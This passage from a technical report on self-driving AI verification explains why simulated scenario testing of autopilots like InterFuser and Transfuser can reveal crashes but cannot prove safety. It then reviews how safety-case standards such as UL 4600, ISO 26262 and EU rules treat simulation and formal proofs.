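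Transfuser's caution at the yellow light was correct. Its top speed is 4 metres per second, so it needs at least 5 seconds just to cross the junction. The tests in which policies did not change lanes are harder to interpret, because each began with a stationary car only about two metres ahead. Transfuser can change lanes if that car is at least 45 metres away. MILE and LMDrive could not change lanes even on an empty road.

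The CARLA Leaderboard, a benchmark with longer routes and up to 200 other vehicles, rarely produced such moments. On four sets of routes, it recorded no crash at a merge for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive. Its score also does not depend on who was at fault. Of 104 crashes in its ordinary traffic, the other vehicles caused 25, and these still lowered the score of the autopilot under test.

### Why a clean result is not UNSAT

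A recorded crash shows that the system can fail, at least in the simulator, so it serves as a counterexample like the one in a SAT answer. But however many simulated drives end safely, they cannot rule out a failure the way an UNSAT answer does.

The traffic-light tests show that a clean result can be misleading. InterFuser and MILE did well when the light turned yellow. When later placed in front of a steady red light, both drove through it, so they may have done well on yellow only because they ignored the lights. The test method had missed this because it concentrates on hard cases, and a steady red light is an easy one.

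All four autopilots failed some case that was easier than one they had passed. The definition of difficulty used here guarantees that a safe response to the easier case exists, but not that the autopilot will find it. With another car 15 metres from a merge, InterFuser merged safely when a stopped vehicle was 40 metres down the road, but crashed in one of five runs when the stopped vehicle was 240 metres away.

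The same test can also give different results when repeated. In one merging case, five runs of InterFuser produced two safe merges, one safe wait and two crashes. A single run would have had a 60 per cent chance of showing no fault.

If a policy drove a random sample of scenarios without crashing, the result would at least give a statistical upper bound on its crash rate. VIVAS chose its scenarios deliberately, so its drives cannot support such a bound. Neither can the drives found by a trained adversary, which are even further from a random sample.

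The strongest argument for these methods is that they test the whole driving system. InterFuser's network proposes a path, a separate safety module adjusts the speed along it, and a conventional controller turns the result into commands. A proof about the network would not cover the module or the controller, whereas the simulated crashes involved all three. The proofs in earlier sections are more general, but none covers a system of this kind. For a model with billions of parameters, tests are therefore the only practical source of evidence about the whole system today.

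### What a safety case accepts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires one but leaves the developer to choose and defend the methods. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also calls for a reasoned argument with evidence. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics and software, was written for conventional code. It recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest integrity levels but does not require it at any level. None of these documents requires a proof about a neural network for approval.

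The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems accepts simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that its simulation tools are credible. Its indicative target is one death per 10 million hours of operation. Using driving data alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. The 1,728 VIVAS drives lasted at most 100 simulated seconds each, or at most 48 hours in total.

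Proofs can reduce this burden if they support one part of the argument. For the claim that a car will not hit the vehicle ahead, a theorem like that of Prebet and colleagues can show that a monitor's rule prevents the collision, provided that the monitor receives the correct distance and speed and the brakes deliver their guaranteed minimum braking. Brake tests can support the assumption about the brakes. The assumption about distance and speed depends on cameras and other sensors, so tests and statistics have to support it.
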